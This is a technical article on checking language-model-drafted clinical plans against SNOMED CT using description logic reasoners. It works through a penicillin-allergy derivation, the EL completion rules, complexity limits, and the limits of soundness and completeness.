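# Checking Clinical Language Model Output with Description Logic Ontologies

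## Ontologies, reasoners and clinical language models

A description logic ontology is a set of logical statements that define a field's terms, written in one of a family of formal languages called description logics. The definitions are exact enough that a program called a reasoner can work out what follows from them. Medicine has a very large ontology of this kind, SNOMED CT, which hospitals in many countries use to code diagnoses, drugs and allergies. Large language models now draft discharge summaries and treatment plans, and some of what they produce is wrong. Since the definitions and the coded records already exist, a reasoner might be able to check a draft against both before anyone acts on it.

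Suppose a patient broke out in hives some years ago while taking penicillin, and a physician recorded a penicillin allergy. The patient now has a dental procedure coming up, and a language model drafts a plan that includes 2 g of amoxicillin by mouth. The case comes, with one change, from *Examples*, a set of worked scenarios from SNOMED International, which maintains SNOMED CT. In the original, a physician orders the amoxicillin, the prescribing software raises an alert based on the allergy list, a skin test confirms the allergy, and the patient gets azithromycin instead.

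A search for matching words would miss the problem, because "penicillin" appears in the record and "amoxicillin" in the plan. What connects them is a piece of general knowledge: amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. Heymans, McKennirey and Phillips (2011), in *Semantic validation of the use of SNOMED CT in HL7 clinical documents*, wrote out the part of SNOMED CT that carries it. In English it comes to four statements:

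- Every amoxicillin tablet has some amoxicillin as an active ingredient.
- Every amoxicillin is an aminopenicillin.
- Every aminopenicillin is a penicillin.
- Every penicillin allergy has some penicillin as its causative agent.

*Penicillin*, *amoxicillin tablet* and *penicillin allergy* are classes (concepts in description logic), which group things of one kind. *Has active ingredient* and *causative agent* are relations, or roles, which link one thing to another. An individual is a single thing, such as this patient, this patient's allergy or the tablet in this order. Each of the four statements is an axiom. The axiom about tablets is usually written AmoxicillinTablet ⊑ ∃hasActiveIngredient.Amoxicillin, where ⊑ means that every member of the class on the left belongs to the class on the right, and ∃ means "has at least one".

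These axioms apply to everyone and don't mention individual patients. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Introduction* says that SNOMED CT's definitions cover "what is always true about the meaning of concepts". Facts about a patient are listed separately, for example that this person has an allergy and that the allergy belongs to the class *penicillin allergy*. Logicians call the general definitions the TBox and the facts about individuals the ABox. A checker for language model output needs both, plus the claims in the draft.

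*Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) defines subsumption as the relation in which one class contains all of another's members in every possible situation that satisfies the axioms. The fragment above has no axiom stating that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but a reasoner infers it by chaining the two axioms about aminopenicillin.

A set of statements is consistent if at least one possible situation makes all of them true together. A consistency check can therefore miss a dangerous prescription. A patient with a penicillin allergy can still swallow amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, so the definitions, the allergy and the prescription are consistent with one another. Detecting the danger requires a further statement that nobody should give a penicillin to such a patient. SNOMED International's *Overview* of clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings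 or advice) uses the same allergy example and attributes the alert to a predefined rule with a condition and an action. The ontology lets one rule about penicillins cover every drug in the class.

A checker is also not much use if it sometimes runs forever. A reasoning problem is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer. Reasoning in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is not decidable in general. In description logics it usually is, because their designers leave out some of what first-order logic can express. How long reasoning takes depends on what they keep. *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning (Technical Report)* (2023) compares two logics. In the smaller one, which has "and", "some" and an empty class, reasoning takes at most polynomial time in the size of the ontology. Adding full negation makes the problem ExpTime-complete,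 which means exponential time in the worst case. In both logics, checking consistency, testing subsumption and computing the full hierarchy of classes reduce to one another efficiently. For instance, one can test whether every amoxicillin is a penicillin by checking whether it is consistent to suppose an amoxicillin that is not a penicillin.

### SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is near the end of that range that requires the least computation. Its designers chose a simple logic so that computation would be efficient, as Mikroyannidi, Stevens and colleagues (2012) explain in *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT*. The logic corresponds to OWL 2 EL, a profile of the Web Ontology Language built for fast reasoning over very large terminologies.

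Its basic unit is the concept, a single clinical meaning with a numerical identifier. Descriptions give concepts human-readable names, so a rule about one concept works whichever synonym a clinician typed. Relationships define concepts in terms of other concepts. They are either subtype relationships, which place a concept under a broader one, or attribute relationships, such as the one linking *penicillin allergy* to its causative agent.

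Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026) report in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* that the December 2025 International Edition of SNOMED CT had over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million descriptions and 1.33 million relationships, and that SNOMED CT is used in over 80 countries. The January 2010 release that Heymans and colleagues worked with had 291,144 concepts. New editions now come out monthly. The US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), lists the November 2026 version with a release date of October 30. Any result from a checker therefore holds for one month's edition.

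A reasoner computes the hierarchy. SNOMED International's *Stated and Inferred Concept Definitions* describes two views of the same content. The stated view contains only the OWL axioms that SNOMED CT's authors assert. A classifier, which is a reasoner that sorts classes, derives the inferred view from those axioms, placing each concept under everything that subsumes it. Most software uses the inferred view because looking up a stored hierarchy is faster than reasoning afresh.

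The form of a definition determines what a reasoner can infer from it. Heymans and colleagues contrast two ways to define a penicillin allergy. A one-way axiom requires every penicillin allergy to have some penicillin as its cause. A two-way axiom adds the converse, that any allergy caused by a penicillin is a penicillin allergy. If a record lists only an allergy caused by amoxicillin, a reasoner needs the two-way axiom to place it under *penicillin allergy*, so that a warning about penicillins will fire.

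The reasoner also does not use concept names. Mikroyannidi and colleagues give the example of *Dizziness present* and *Paralysis present*, which the reasoner correctly places under *Clinical finding present* because their definitions share a pattern. *On examination - joint effusion present* has a different definition, so the reasoner does not place it there despite the "present" in its name, and a rule written for present findings would not apply to it.

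### From draft to verdict

Checking a language model's draft takes four steps: extract the claims from the text, link them to concepts, reason over them together with the patient's record, and then block, flag or revise the draft. Researchers have built each of these steps, though they often use something other than a description logic reasoner for the third.

Extraction turns prose into statements that can be true or false. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system in which a language model rewrites a hospital summary as short claims, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. When summaries by human clinicians were instead split at full stops, 19.8% of the resulting sentences were not proper propositions, and many of these were fragments, orders or questions. With rewriting, the figure was 0.4%. Rewriting also introduces errors. One draft reported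 that a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram had shown no sign of several conditions, including orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. The extractor produced the claim that the echocardiogram showed no orbital cellulitis, which makes no sense because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart.

Entity linking then finds the medical terms in each claim and assigns them to concepts. In the dental case, "amoxicillin" has to be linked to the right substance, and the software has to find the allergy in the record. The allergy can be hard to find because SNOMED International shows two accepted ways to store it. One system records the substance *penicillin* in an allergy field, and another records the finding *allergy to penicillin*. SNOMED International's *Enabling Clinical Decision Support* explains that software can get the substance from the finding by following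 the causative-agent relationship. According to the same guide, someone must first have mapped the drugs in the ordering system to SNOMED CT substances.

The reasoner then takes the definitions, the patient facts and the claims, and determines, for example, whether the drug in the plan is a penicillin. The closest recent system to this is VerClin, described in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026). VerClin turns a patient's case into structured statements and compares them with coded guideline conditions. It classifies each condition as entailed, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown. If a term links to its concept only ambiguously, or to a broader or narrower one, VerClin generally treats the condition as unknown. Its purpose-built reasoner uses four truth values, whereas a standard description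 logic uses two.

VerClin also uses its reasoner at a different stage, to select guidance before the language model writes. The model then receives an instruction to include that guidance. Fan and colleagues state that they have no output checker and do not claim that every statement in the answer follows from a proof. Reasoning beforehand may well improve what a model writes, but it cannot catch an amoxicillin order that the model adds on its own.

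Most systems that check the output use other methods. VeriFact retrieves relevant facts from the patient's notes and uses a language model to check each claim against them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that does not use a language model. It breaks both the summary and the record into small propositions and compares them using fixed tests for negation, implication, timing and numbers, along with a measure of textual similarity. The checker always gives the same result for the same input, whereas a language model may not.

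The right response to a bad verdict depends on how certain the recorded information is. Blocking stops the text or order from going through, flagging leaves the decision to a clinician, and revision sends the draft back to the model. In the dental scenario, the allergy entry was still "unconfirmed" when the alert appeared, and the physician referred the patient to a specialist, whereas a hard block would have treated the suspected allergy as confirmed. Chung and colleagues suggest using VeriFact's scores to accept a text, or to reject and revise it, before a clinician sees it. *VERGE* (2026) includes revision in its process of extracting symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, labeling each claim either "verified" or "refine". If the model marks a symptom as absent, VERGE searches the note for text affirming it, and returns the claim for refinement if it finds such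 text and the text passes the other checks.

### Contradictions, contraindications and unsupported claims

A checker needs different knowledge to find different kinds of errors worth catching. A contradiction is a claim that cannot be true given the patient's record and the definitions. In the draft for the dental patient, for example, a claim that the patient has no allergy to any penicillin would contradict the record.

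A contraindication is a situation in which a drug must not be given for safety reasons. The draft may describe the situation accurately and still be dangerous. SNOMED International gives the example of a clinician who orders warfarin, a blood thinner, for a pregnant patient. The meanings of "pregnant" and "warfarin" don't rule out the combination, so the checker needs medical knowledge that goes beyond definitions. Amoxicillin for the allergic patient is also a contraindication. Related drugs can be harder to check than members of the same class. SNOMED CT groups substances by structure, but how similar two drugs must be before an allergy to one should trigger a warning about the other is not well defined. SNOMED International advises that reliable checking of such cross-reactions generally needs an outside source.

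An unsupported claim is a statement with no basis in the patient record or cited source, though it may be true. In one summary that VeriFact checked, the patient arrived with vomiting, which the retrieved notes did not mention. A description logic reasoner does not flag such a claim by default, because it treats anything absent from the data as unknown, not false.

Published labels do not exactly match these definitions. VeriFact's "Not Supported" covers both contradictions and partly supported claims, while "Not Addressed" covers claims the record does not mention. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) separates "contradicted" from "not addressed" more strictly and counts certainty as part of a claim. It labels a draft's claim of pneumonia "contradicted" if the reference only raises the possibility. In ordinary logic the two statements are compatible, since a possible pneumonia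 may turn out to be a real one. A reasoner would detect the mismatch only if its input represented degrees of certainty explicitly.

Clinicians also find these distinctions hard to make. Three of them labelled each of VeriFact's claims, and their overall agreement on short claims from model-written summaries was 88.5%. Agreement fell to 34.0% on claims that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported", and to 31.1% on claims that at least one had marked "Not Addressed". Some drop is inevitable, because these subsets exclude every claim that all three gave the usual label, "Supported". But the drop is large enough that separate scores for detecting contradictions and unsupported claims deserve some suspicion.

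### What a proof covers

If the input to a sound reasoner is true, every conclusion it draws is also true. If the reasoner is also complete, it can derive everything that follows from that input within its logic. The hospital needs a guarantee about the whole pipeline, that a draft which passes is free of the errors in question. The reasoner can't guarantee this because language models and people supply its input, which may be wrong.

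*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) measured translation errors in a related task. Language models translated treatment guidelines into formal rules, and Z3, a logic solver, checked the rules for conflicts. The paper describes the solver's output as "formally correct relative to its input", but when an expert audited 565 of the translated rules, only 80.1% matched the original text exactly. The most common fault, in 63 of 111 faulty rules, was lost context, which the solver cannot detect. For example, a recommendation under a heading about type 2 diabetes could become a rule for patients in general because the sentence itself never mentioned diabetes.

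The definitions can be wrong too. Mikroyannidi and colleagues cite a finding that SNOMED CT's axioms implied that an injury of the pelvis was an injury of the foot. This is anatomically wrong but logically consistent, so the reasoner did not flag it. The patient record can also be misleading. Chung and colleagues point out that VeriFact treats everything in a patient's notes as true, including old errors that someone has since corrected elsewhere. SNOMED International's own scenario contains what looks like a mistake. After the positive skin test, its table of the coded allergy has "Confirmed present" as the SNOMED CT value but "refuted" in the corresponding field of FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. A checker that relied on the FHIR field would let the amoxicillin through even if its reasoning was sound.

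An imperfect pipeline can still be useful. Zeba and colleagues' fixed tests reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries, which is far from a guarantee but might save a clinician work. Xie and Du's system mistranslated about one rule in five. Even with those errors left uncorrected, it detected conflicts with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.861, against 0.298 for GPT-5 working directly from the text. The margin is wide, but the comparison probably favors the pipeline. The test pairs came from its own output before experts corrected them, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

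## What the logic can prove about contradictions and contraindications

The reasoner's part of the pipeline is small enough to write out in full. SNOMED CT's definitions use a description logic named EL, which allows four kinds of class description:

- a class name, such as *Penicillin*
- ⊤, the class of everything
- C ⊓ D, the class of things that belong to both C and D
- ∃r.C, the class of things that have relation r to at least one member of C

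An axiom has the form C ⊑ D, and an ontology is a finite list of axioms. A two-way definition counts as two axioms, one in each direction.

Logicians give these symbols a meaning through interpretations. An interpretation represents one possible situation as a non-empty set of things, with a subset for each class name and a set of pairs for each relation. C ⊓ D is the overlap of the subsets for C and D, and ∃r.C contains every thing that r links to some member of C. The axiom C ⊑ D holds if the subset for C lies inside the subset for D. A model of an ontology is an interpretation in which all the ontology's axioms hold, and the ontology entails a statement if the statement holds in every model.

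SNOMED CT goes slightly beyond plain EL. According to SNOMED International's *Feature overview*, it also lets modelers place one relation under another, chain relations, make a relation transitive or reflexive, and attach single data values. It does not allow "or", "not", "only" or counting.

### Adding consequences until nothing new follows

*Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) gave a procedure that finds every subsumption between the named classes of an EL ontology. It first breaks long axioms into short ones, adding new class names for the pieces where necessary. Every axiom then has one of four forms: A ⊑ B, A ⊓ B ⊑ C, A ⊑ ∃r.B or ∃r.A ⊑ B.

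The procedure then keeps two kinds of lists. For each class A, the list S(A) holds the classes already known to contain A. At the start these are only A itself and ⊤. For each relation r, the list R(r) holds pairs (A, B) such that every A is known to have relation r to some B. These lists start empty, and four rules extend them:

1. If S(A) contains B and the ontology has B ⊑ C, add C to S(A).
2. If S(A) contains both B and C and the ontology has B ⊓ C ⊑ D, add D to S(A).
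3. If S(A) contains B and the ontology has B ⊑ ∃r.C, add the pair (A, C) to R(r).
4. If R(r) contains (A, B), S(B) contains C, and the ontology has ∃r.C ⊑ D, add D to S(A).

Further rules deal with the extras, such as chains of relations. The procedure stops when no rule can add anything.

Each rule application adds at least one entry and removes none. With n class names and m relations, the S lists can hold about n² entries and the R lists about n²m, so the procedure stops after at most about n² + n²m applications. Each application takes polynomial time, so the whole run does too. The procedure also needs no guessing or backtracking.

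A polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that a program is fast. Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík point out in *The Incredible ELK* that testing every pair of SNOMED CT's roughly 300,000 concepts, at one millisecond per test, would take about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. A reasoner that adds consequences avoids most of this work because it never examines a subsumption that doesn't hold. SNOMED CT entails about 5 million subsumptions, less than 0.01% of the possible pairs. Kazakov and colleagues' reasoner, ELK, computed them in as little as 5 seconds on a quad-core computer, while older EL reasoners took between 25 seconds and 10 minutes.

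Brandt (2004) proved a polynomial time bound for reasoning over EL ontologies of this form, but some of the medical literature is more pessimistic than these results warrant. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) described machine reasoning as taking at least exponential time, which was already wrong for EL, and described reasoning over some 350,000 concepts as unsolved in practice.

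### The amoxicillin case, line by line

Let *Case* stand for the dental patient under the drafted plan. *Case* is an individual, and SNOMED CT's logic has no individuals. But an EL reasoner can treat a named individual as a class with one member, and Kazakov and colleagues show that their procedure handles such classes like any others, provided the axioms use them in certain safe ways.

The derivation below uses the four axioms from Heymans and colleagues, one fact from the draft, one fact from the record, and a safety axiom. SNOMED CT does not include the relations *prescribed* and *hasAllergy*, so a checker's designers would have to add them.

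| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case ⊑ ∃prescribed.AmoxicillinTablet | the draft |
| 2 | AmoxicillinTablet ⊑ ∃hasActiveIngredient.Amoxicillin | SNOMED CT |
| 3 | Amoxicillin ⊑ Aminopenicillin | SNOMED CT |
| 4 | Aminopenicillin ⊑ Penicillin | SNOMED CT |
| 5 | Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | AmoxicillinTablet ⊑ ∃hasActiveIngredient.Penicillin | lines 2 and 5 |
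| 7 | Case ⊑ ∃prescribed.∃hasActiveIngredient.Penicillin | lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | Case ⊑ ∃hasAllergy.PenicillinAllergy | the record |
| 9 | PenicillinAllergy ⊑ ∃causativeAgent.Penicillin | SNOMED CT |
| 10 | Case ⊑ ∃hasAllergy.∃causativeAgent.Penicillin | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ∃prescribed.∃hasActiveIngredient.Penicillin ⊓ ∃hasAllergy.∃causativeAgent.Penicillin ⊑ UnsafePlan | the added safety axiom |
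| 12 | Case ⊑ UnsafePlan | lines 7, 10 and 11 |

Line 12 is the flag. A checker could show a clinician the lines that led to it as the reason for the alert.

Line 11 refers to the cause of the allergy rather than the class *PenicillinAllergy*, so it also covers a record that lists only an allergy caused by amoxicillin. It has *UnsafePlan* on the right, which makes the left side a sufficient condition. As SNOMED International's *Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Definitions* explains, a classifier can't infer that something belongs under a class that has no sufficient definition. If the two sides were swapped, line 11 would describe unsafe plans but couldn't identify them. Line 9 omits a relation called RoleGroup, which stands between the allergy and its causative agent in the OWL version that Heymans and colleagues used. The safety axiom would have to include RoleGroup to match the real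 definitions.

There is no flag without line 11, because everything else in the table can be true when *UnsafePlan* has no members, and so doesn't prove that *Case* belongs there. Line 11 is a rule about conduct, and SNOMED CT is unlikely to supply one because SNOMED International's *Knowledge Representation* limits the terminology's definitions to what is necessarily true of a concept. For example, the definition of a heart attack gives the heart muscle as the site and an infarct as the abnormality, but leaves out crushing chest pain because some patients don't have it.

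Prescribing software therefore gets its contraindications from somewhere else. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Clinical Decision Support Guide* places rules in a separate knowledge base and describes how one supplier, First Databank, maintains them. The company links SNOMED CT codes to its own small ontology of conditions relevant to prescribing. Some links are obvious. For example, the SNOMED CT code for asthma links to the company's own asthma concept, which is needed because asthma is a reason not to prescribe the beta blocker propranolol. Other links require clinical knowledge, such as the one from the code for draining amniotic fluid under ultrasound guidance to pregnancy. According to the guide, there are thousands of drug-condition contraindications. How many of them can be written as axioms is an empirical question.

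### Why a contradiction needs disjointness

A reasoner working in plain EL can't find a contradiction, whatever the record and the draft contain. *Statistical EL is ExpTime-complete* (2019) notes that every EL ontology is consistent. This is because every EL axiom holds in a model with a single object that belongs to every class and has every relation to itself.

In one of SNOMED International's allergy scenarios, a nurse asks a new patient about allergies and enters the code *No known allergy*. Suppose another clinician later adds a penicillin allergy, and a language model then copies the old entry into a summary. A person can see the conflict from the word "No", but the reasoner treats the codes only as names and allows the patient to belong to both.

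The remedy is an axiom stating that two classes have no members in common. Logicians write the empty class as ⊥, so C ⊓ D ⊑ ⊥ makes C and D disjoint. If a draft claims that the dental patient has no allergy to any penicillin, a checker can write the claim as Case ⊓ ∃hasAllergy.∃causativeAgent.Penicillin ⊑ ⊥. Line 10 of the derivation shows that *Case* is a subclass of the second of these classes, so the reasoner concludes Case ⊑ ⊥, which means that no such patient can exist and the draft contradicts the record. Baader and colleagues prove that reasoning still runs in polynomial time with ⊥ in the language, so checking a plain denial like this one takes little computation.

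Negation requires much more computation when conclusions depend on it. For example, a rule that anyone without a penicillin allergy may have amoxicillin means that everyone either has a penicillin allergy or may have amoxicillin. If the available facts don't settle which applies, a reasoner has to follow both possibilities. Twenty such independent choices give about a million combinations. Baader and colleagues show that reasoning with negation still takes exponential time in the worst case, even if an ontology negates only class names.

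SNOMED International's *Feature overview* lists both negation and disjointness among the constructs that SNOMED CT does not support. It attributes the exclusion of negation, "or" and "only" to the time classifiers would need, both to prepare releases and to classify new expressions in working software. That explanation doesn't cover disjointness, which in theory adds little computation. The organization's documents also aren't entirely consistent about disjointness, since its *Profile specification* excludes only one kind of class axiom, which is not the ordinary kind that makes two classes disjoint. In the notes on its *SNOMED CT OWL2 EL Logic Profile*, one adviser comments that SNOMED CT "will need a way of stating disjointness", and a separate comment rules out negation as "too large a change". For now, a checker's designers would probably have to write their own disjointness axioms.

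Anyone adding disjointness axioms would have to choose them carefully. In the January 2006 release, Héja and colleagues found the concept *acute on chronic* under both *acute* and *chronic*. An axiom making *acute* and *chronic* disjoint would have made *acute on chronic* an empty class, and the reasoner would have reported a contradiction for every patient with such a condition. Without the axiom, the reasoner accepts the double placement whether or not it is correct, just as it accepts other logically consistent errors in the definitions.

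### Flags and inconsistency

If line 11 ended in ⊥ instead of *UnsafePlan*, the dangerous plan would be logically impossible, and the patient's actual record and plan would make the knowledge base inconsistent.

Making the ontology inconsistent is a poor way to raise an alarm. An ontology entails whatever holds in all its models, and an inconsistent ontology has no models, so it entails every statement. Baader and colleagues' procedure therefore treats every subsumption as proved once it derives that a named individual belongs to ⊥. If a hospital kept all its patients in one knowledge base, a single bad order would let the reasoner prove that every other plan was unsafe, and also that every plan was empty. An axiom ending in ⊥ would also be false, since patients do sometimes receive drugs they are allergic to. If the axiom ends in a named class instead, the reasoner can still report a second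 danger in the same plan. The designers can also use different names for different dangers, so that the alert specifies the problem.

Inconsistency is the right test for contradictions, but a checker has to isolate its source. The safe order is to check the patient's record on its own first, then add one claim from the draft at a time. If the record is consistent but becomes inconsistent when a claim is added, the claim contradicts the record. If the record is already inconsistent, every claim fails this test, and the record also entails every claim.

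### The patient's own allergen

Line 11 covers only penicillins. A hospital would prefer one general rule that no plan may include a drug containing the patient's own allergen, but EL can't express it. The rule has to follow one chain of relations from the plan to an ingredient and another from the patient to the cause of an allergy, then require both chains to end at the same substance. EL has no variables and no other way to require this match. Constructs that compare the ends of two chains are called role-value maps, and Baader and colleagues note that adding them to EL without restriction makes reasoning undecidable. They allow a limited form in which a chain of relations implies a single relation, but this doesn't compare two chains.

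One workaround is to copy line 11 for each substance, replacing *Penicillin* with *Codeine*, *Aspirin* and so on. SNOMED International's *Clinical decision support* has a rule of this type, which detects an order for a tablet containing aspirin and codeine when the patient has reacted badly to codeine before. The number of axioms grows linearly with the number of substances, so reasoning remains polynomial.

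The copying can't be automatic, though. Penicillin is a substance, so a patient with a penicillin allergy also has an allergy caused by some substance, and every tablet contains some substance. A copy of line 11 for the class *Substance* would flag every drug for every patient with any drug allergy. Someone must choose classes narrow enough to be medically meaningful. SNOMED International recommends classes based on a drug's structure or disposition and advises against classes based on its therapeutic role.

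The alternative is a rule language with variables. El-Sappagh, Franda and colleagues (2018), in *SNOMED CT standard ontology based on the ontology for general medical science*, note that designers can add if-then rules to an OWL 2 ontology using the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL). A rule that checks orders against allergies has to work with classes. It flags the order if the allergy list contains class X, the order contains substance Y, and the hierarchy places Y under X. A rule that looked for one substance that is both in the tablet and the cause of the allergy would miss the dental case, because the amoxicillin in the new tablet is not the penicillin that caused hives years ago. A fixed set of class-based rules runs in polynomial time over a stored hierarchy. Reasoning with unrestricted SWRL rules and full OWL is undecidable, but it becomes decidable if the variables can stand only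 for individuals named in the data.

Using the class that the clinician entered avoids the problem with *Substance*, except when the clinician entered *Substance* itself. SNOMED International's guide gives a second way to record that a patient has no known allergies, by entering an allergy to *Substance* and marking it as refuted. A rule that ignored the status field would flag every drug for a patient with no allergies. The guide also warns that software must follow the hierarchy in both directions. If a patient reacted to a combination product and the ingredient responsible is known, an order for that ingredient alone should trigger an alert too.

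### What other kinds of rules cost

Many contraindications involve more than class membership. The table shows how hard reasoning becomes with some additions to EL. Baader and colleagues prove these results except the last, which they take from earlier work by Baader. An ExpTime-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time.

| Addition to EL | Example | Cost of reasoning |
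|---|---|---|
| disjointness | no allergy is both confirmed and ruled out | polynomial |
| "equal to" and "greater than" for numbers | a tablet with more than 500 mg | polynomial |
| "at most" together with "greater than" | kidney function at most 30, kidney function above 30 | ExpTime-hard |
| "or" | every stroke is ischemic or hemorrhagic | ExpTime-complete |
| "not" | anyone without a penicillin allergy may have amoxicillin | ExpTime-complete |
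| "at least two" | two prescribed products that contain acetaminophen | ExpTime-complete |
| unrestricted role-value maps | a drug that contains the patient's own allergen | undecidable |

These are worst cases, and real ontologies may be much easier. Kazakov and colleagues note that well-optimized reasoners for expressive logics often perform well despite bad worst-case bounds. But they also report that no conventional general-purpose reasoner could classify the EL version of OpenGALEN, a medical ontology with only about 23,000 concepts, while every existing EL reasoner could.

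#### Numerical thresholds

Metformin, a diabetes drug, is contraindicated if the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, is below 30. SNOMED CT's logic can't express "below 30" because, according to SNOMED International's *Profile specification*, it can attach a single number to a concept but not a range.

Baader and colleagues add numbers to EL through a concrete domain, which is a set of values with fixed tests on them. Their domain of rational numbers has tests for "equal to q" and "greater than q". A designer could express "below 30" by storing the eGFR with a minus sign and testing for "greater than −30". Reasoning becomes harder when the same value has thresholds in both directions. A patient's eGFR is either at most 30 or above it, so if the value is unknown, the reasoner must again follow both possibilities. Baader and colleagues prove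 that any concrete domain that forces such choices makes subsumption ExpTime-hard.

A hospital can usually avoid this. A laboratory result is an exact number, so a line of ordinary code can compare it with 30 and give the reasoner a class name such as *EGFRBelow30*. Another safety axiom then works like line 11, in polynomial time. But the proof no longer includes the comparison or the choice of which result to use if there are several.

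#### Dose

A 2 g dose of amoxicillin may be right for an adult but far too much for an infant. Checking a limit per kilogram of body weight requires multiplication, and checking a daily total across several products requires a sum. Baader and colleagues' domain supports neither, because it can only compare values and add a fixed amount to one of them. Richer concrete domains exist, but the ExpTime-hardness result applies to any of them that can force an either-or choice. Here too, the practical solution is to do the arithmetic before running the reasoner.

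Counting is harder to move out of the logic because it can depend on the hierarchy. Detecting that a patient is getting acetaminophen from two products requires knowing what each product contains and that they are different products. OWL 2 EL doesn't support counting, "or", "not" or "only", according to W3C's *Standalone Profile EL*. Samwald's *Genomic CDS* uses the more expressive OWL 2 for decision support based on patients' genes. Its ontology relies heavily on counting, and Samwald offered it to developers as an interesting test for new reasoners with better performance, which suggests that it was demanding for existing ones.

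#### Time

A record of draining amniotic fluid indicates a current pregnancy only for a limited time. A patient who had the procedure in March is probably no longer pregnant the next February, when a draft proposes warfarin. *No known allergy* can also go out of date, because it describes what the patient told the nurse on one particular day. EL cannot express "now", "since" or "within 48 hours".

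Temporal description logics add operators such as "always" and "until". If the underlying logic has full negation, reasoning takes at least exponential time in the worst case, and some combinations are undecidable, especially if relations between things must stay fixed over time. A simpler method is to have ordinary software select the facts that hold on the date of the order and pass only those to the reasoner. This keeps reasoning in polynomial time, but someone has to decide how long each kind of entry stays valid.

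#### Probability

Contraindications often rest on risks, such as the chance that a patient with a penicillin allergy will also react to a related antibiotic. SNOMED International places probabilistic knowledge outside SNOMED CT's scope. A designer could use statistical EL, which adds statements about the proportion of one class that belongs to another, but *Statistical EL is ExpTime-complete* shows that reasoning in this logic takes exponential time in the worst case. The result would still be a proportion, so the designer would also have to decide how much risk should trigger a flag.

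#### Exceptions

Some patients should get a drug despite a contraindication. If a pregnant patient has syphilis and a penicillin allergy, clinicians desensitize the patient and then give penicillin, because no alternative reliably protects the fetus. Line 11 would flag this plan. Ordinary description logics are monotonic, meaning that adding information never cancels a conclusion, so no further fact could remove the flag. The designer could write the exception into the axiom ("unless the patient has been desensitized"), but "unless" brings back negation and the extra computation it requires.

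Defeasible description logics allow axioms that typically hold, and more specific axioms can override them. How hard these logics are to reason with depends on how they define "typically". Some are no harder than the logic they extend, and others are much harder. An override still has to be in the ontology before the case arises, though, and it can't be used to weigh the benefit for one patient against the risk.

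*Reasoning with Contextual Knowledge and Influence Diagrams* (2020) comes closer to that kind of weighing. It combines EL with influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and payoffs that software can use to calculate which choice has the best expected result. Checking subsumption in EL still takes polynomial time, but calculating probabilities in these graphs is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time method is known. A hospital would also need figures for the probabilities and for how bad each outcome is, which seems the bigger obstacle. For most drugs, it is probably better to show a clinician the flag and let them override it.

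### What soundness and completeness guarantee

Baader and colleagues prove that, for a consistent ontology, once their procedure stops, S(A) contains B or ⊥ if and only if A ⊑ B holds in every model of the axioms. This covers both soundness (whatever is in the lists follows from the axioms) and completeness (whatever follows between named classes is in the lists).

Soundness is easier to prove than completeness because the starting entries are trivially true and each rule adds only what follows from the axioms and the existing entries. To prove completeness, suppose the procedure stops without putting *UnsafePlan* or ⊥ in S(Case). Baader and colleagues use the finished lists to build a situation in which every axiom holds but *Case* is not in *UnsafePlan*. This counterexample shows that the flag doesn't follow from the input.

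ELK saves time by skipping conclusions that it doesn't need for the hierarchy, and Kazakov and colleagues' completeness theorem for these optimized rules covers only conclusions of the form "A belongs to the named class B" or "A is empty". In their worked example, the finished run shows which named classes contain A, but not whether every A has relation R to some B. A checker that asked ELK only for the hierarchy might miss a danger that the designers had described but not named. The theorem covers the danger once it has a name, such as *UnsafePlan* in line 11. The ontology must also stay within the logic that the reasoner supports, which was only part of OWL 2 EL for the version of ELK that Kazakov and colleagues describe.

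A flag is therefore correct if the input is true. The input includes the definitions, the safety axioms, the facts from the record, the claims that software extracted from the draft, and the results of any earlier calculations. The program must also implement the procedure without bugs, because the theorem covers only the procedure itself.

When no flag appears, the logic guarantees only that no danger follows from this input. The plan may still be unsafe. In another of SNOMED International's scenarios, a patient with a severe peanut allergy gets a prescription for isotretinoin, an acne drug. The capsules contain peanut oil, so the prescribing software issues a high-priority alert, and the physician cancels the order. A version of line 11 for peanuts would have missed this danger, because line 11 covers only active ingredients and the oil is an inactive one. Adding a relation for inactive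 ingredients would help only if they were recorded, and SNOMED International warns that most drug terminologies, including SNOMED CT, document them poorly.

Because EL is monotonic, a missing allergy, ingredient or safety axiom can prevent a flag but never create one. A false entry can create an unnecessary flag. If a false entry replaces a true one, as when someone codes the wrong drug, the reasoner may both raise the wrong flag and miss the right one.

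## Unsupported claims and missing information

A consistency check can miss an invented diagnosis, because the diagnosis may neither conflict with the record nor break a safety axiom. For example, if the plan for the dental patient also mentions type 2 diabetes, and nothing in the record does, the check finds no inconsistency.

The reasoner can prove neither that this patient has diabetes nor that the patient doesn't, because a model of the ontology and the record can contain facts that nobody wrote down. The patient has diabetes in some models and not in others. Logicians call this the open-world assumption. Most databases make the opposite, closed-world assumption, so if a clinic's schedule has no row for a patient on Tuesday, the patient is taken to have no appointment that day.

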